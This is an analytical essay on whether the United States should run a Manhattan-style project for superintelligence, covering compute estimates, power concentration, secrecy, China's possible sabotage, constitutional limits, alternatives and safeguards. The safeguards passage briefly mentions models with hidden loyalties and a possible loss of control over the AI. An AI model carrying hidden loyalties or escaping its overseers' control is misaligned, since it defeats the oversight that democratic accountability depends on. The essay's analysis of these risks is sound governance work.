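In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated what a Manhattan-style project could achieve. They assumed that the US government would pool private compute and spend 0.8 per cent of GDP, NASA's share at the peak of Apollo, which was then about $244 billion a year. They concluded that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 500 times as many as the largest training run so far. The calculation has five steps:

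1. The project spends 80 per cent of its money on hardware. At first, each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, and this improves by 30 per cent a year.
2. Three years of purchases therefore provide 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10, or about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second.
3. The chips train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They run at 40 per cent of their peak speed but use less precise arithmetic, which doubles the rate. This gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
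4. As a check, Berg and Ho extend the trend in Nvidia's sales. This gives the United States the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure lies between the two results.
5. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project's orders priority.

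The estimate assumes ample political support and enough chips at normal prices. A war over Taiwan might lead the government to start such a project but would also cut off the chip supply. Developers also need smaller trial runs before a very large one, and extra money does little to shorten them.

Private spending has since caught up with this scenario. By early 2026, AI investment in the United States had reached the same share of GDP as the Apollo program. Five American companies' total capital spending worldwide, including spending unrelated to AI, is now almost as much each quarter as Berg and Ho budgeted for a year. The government would no longer have to provide Apollo-scale funding, but it could still bring the chips together.

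Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which would bring progress forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later estimates give a similar answer. At the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a merger would have saved it

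log 3.5 / log 4 ≈ 0.9 years

or about eleven months. The gain in ability might be smaller, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute. Pooling would also have a cost that the estimate leaves out. If one training run used every American AI chip for 100 days, none would be left to run the models that people and businesses already use.

### One leader and no rivals

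A single state project would answer to the president, who might use it to seize power. Aschenbrenner replies that the US armed forces could already seize power, and that laws, courts and generals who refuse unlawful orders have prevented it. The country does not let companies own nuclear weapons as a check on its army. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a company's chief executive, but it relies on generals and soldiers whom the project's own AI could replace. One forum estimate attributes most of the risk of extreme power concentration to scenarios involving a head of government. Harris and Harris accept that a political appointee in charge of the project might become more powerful than any leader in history.

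A merger would also remove the competitors who could expose misconduct or offer the government's critics an equally good model. Aschenbrenner sees an advantage in this, because a single project could give up part of its lead to work on safety, whereas separate companies would first have to agree. He expects private companies to sell civilian products once the dangerous period is over. But until then, a few officials would have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would make a coup easier. Congress could get some of the safety benefit without a merger by letting competitors agree on a slower pace, as Amodei has asked.

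### How much could stay secret?

An AI project could not be hidden the way the atomic bomb project was. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it to foreign governments, and American reporters would be able to see anything Beijing could. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid repeating the secrecy of the 1940s and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

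Voters and legislators could not control the project without knowing what its models could do and whose orders the models followed. Harris and Harris expect the project to restrict much of this information to prevent leaks. They argue that a public commitment to democratic oversight would help the United States win allies, because China could not credibly make the same promise. That gives a president much more reason to announce oversight than to let it work when it becomes inconvenient.

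Their funding plan would weaken Congress's control over spending, one of its main powers. They recommend "no-year" money, which an agency can keep from one year to the next, so that budget disputes in Congress cannot freeze the project. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of this control by granting such money. A compromise would be to fund buildings this way and have Congress approve the project's running costs every year.

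### Would it provoke China?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the countries it was meant to outrun. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They expect China to notice the project and act before the United States gains a decisive advantage. China could hack the training runs or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. They think this threat already discourages every major power from trying to dominate through AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and would rather preserve it than start an open race.

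Harris and Harris reply that superintelligence would threaten China no matter who built it, so leaving the work to companies would not prevent sabotage. They also point out that China has already announced 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion at market exchange rates) of investment in AI infrastructure.

A government project would still make the danger worse, especially if, as proposed, it included operations to delay Chinese AI from the first day. If China discovered them, it would have a much stronger reason to retaliate than if it saw companies competing for customers.

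Mutual sabotage is not a safe basis for peace either, because each side would have to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence, and neither can measure that from outside the other's data centres. A government that overestimated its rival's progress could attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

### Would it slow innovation?

Adam Thierer makes the economic case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would choose which companies and methods to support, and companies would then try to please officials instead of customers. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s led the federal board that controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish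 it.

The Manhattan Project is a counterexample to Thierer's objection, since it built a new kind of weapon in about three years. But it had one goal and one customer, while AI has many uses that no planning office could foresee. In computing, the government did well by paying for early research and leaving companies to develop the products. The objection therefore applies more to a government that runs the whole industry than to one that supervises a narrow military project. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might welcome the delay, but a project designed for speed would not be a sensible way to get it.

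Thierer's point about free expression bears more directly on democracy. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With similar influence over an AI company, officials could press it to change how its models answer political questions. Even a small public stake might give them that influence, without a Manhattan-style project.

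### What the Constitution allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike was about to stop production. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from the Constitution or from Congress and had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it.

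Justice Robert Jackson added a scale that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes.

A president could not lawfully nationalise OpenAI by decree, even in wartime. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but the Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953.

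Congress could authorise a takeover, as it did for fissile material in 1946. The Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay just compensation, which usually means market value. By Harris and Harris's figures, buying OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking would take most of a year's discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress votes on annually. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would almost certainly fail in court. Nationalisation would cost much less if the companies had already collapsed.

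Free-speech law limits how far the government can restrict private research, as Daniel Bernstein's successful challenge to encryption licensing showed. The government could probably defend requiring a licence to release dangerous models more easily than requiring one to publish papers about how to train them. It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects a model's weights. The presidential order on classified information lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Data on atomic weapons are the main exception.

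A state project would avoid many of these limits. Its research would be government information from the start, and its staff would sign secrecy agreements. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. Nationalisation would also remove a possible opponent of the government. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon for punishing its speech, but the managers of a government laboratory would work for any officials they wanted to challenge.

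### Four alternatives

The main alternatives to a single state-run project differ in how well they protect the models, who can hold the project to account and who could misuse it. Only private development exists on a large scale today, so the rest of the table is based on judgement and experience with other technologies.

| Arrangement | Security | Accountability | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
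| Single state-run project | Strong protection against theft, but one obvious target | Voters and Congress, if secrecy leaves them enough information | Highest from the head of government |
| Regulated private developers | Varies between companies | Regulators and courts, though companies know more than they do | From executives, with rivals and the state as checks |
| Several state-backed projects | Strong, but with more sites to protect | Projects can check each other's claims | Still high if all answer to one leader |
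| Allied public-private partnership | Shared intelligence, but more people with access | Several legislatures and courts | Lower if partners have real votes |
| Multinational project without the superpowers | Weaker, though also a less tempting target | Voters in the member countries | Low inside the project, but it cannot stop others |

Regulated private development would keep the government separate from the companies it checks. Its weakness is security, but a government can improve security without owning the companies. Harris and Harris recommend protecting the developers even if no national project follows, for example by having people with sabotage experience look for vulnerabilities in new data centres. Regulators would also need access to models that companies keep for internal use.

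Several state-backed AI projects would preserve some competition. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. Each laboratory could criticise the other's designs, but both worked for the same government, so the competition did not limit the president's authority over the weapons. To protect democracy, the AI projects would need separate owners, or leaders whom the president could not easily replace.

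Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies modelled on the wartime Quebec Agreement between Britain and the United States. The agreement is a poor model because Congress ended the partnership in 1946 without knowing that the agreement existed. An AI alliance would need a public treaty that legislatures had approved.

Intelsat is a better precedent. The United States and other countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites. A private American company, Comsat, held 61 per cent at first, but it could not make major decisions without the support of some other members. A similar rule for AI would stop an American president or company from acting alone, but only if the partners could also stop the models from running. If all the data centres were in the United States, a partner's vote would be worth little in a dispute.

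Countries other than the United States and China could also build AI together, much as twelve European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. These countries have important parts of the chip supply chain but little compute. At the end of 2025, China and the five largest American owners held at least 76 per cent of the world's AI compute, and other American companies held some of the rest. For now, a joint project would be more useful for public services and safety research than for matching the frontier. It would make its members less dependent on foreign models, but it could not protect them from a superpower that misused a stronger model.

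### Safeguards for a state project

If Congress did create a state project, it would need at least these safeguards, several of which Harris and Harris recommend:

1. A law would define the project's purpose and end its powers on a fixed date unless Congress renewed them.
2. The Senate would confirm the project's leaders. A congressional committee with its own technical experts would question researchers directly, and the law would protect staff who reported problems.
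3. Several people from separate institutions would have to approve major uses of the AI. Nobody could use the strongest models alone, and the project would keep a record of every instruction.
4. Models would obey the law instead of any individual, and outside testers would check them for hidden loyalties before an agency used them.
5. Courts, Congress and independent developers would have access to comparable AI, so that the president's staff were not the only people with its help.
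6. Overseers could halt development after a serious theft, a loss of control over the AI or a failure of the safeguards themselves.
7. The law would set out how civilian uses would return to the open market.

These rules would slow the project. Harris and Harris admit that oversight takes time to build, and a government that believed China was about to win would be tempted to postpone it. Congress didn't set up its joint committee on atomic energy until 1946, after the bomb had been used, but it could still take control of the plants. If oversight came that late for superintelligence, the people running the project might be able to resist Congress.
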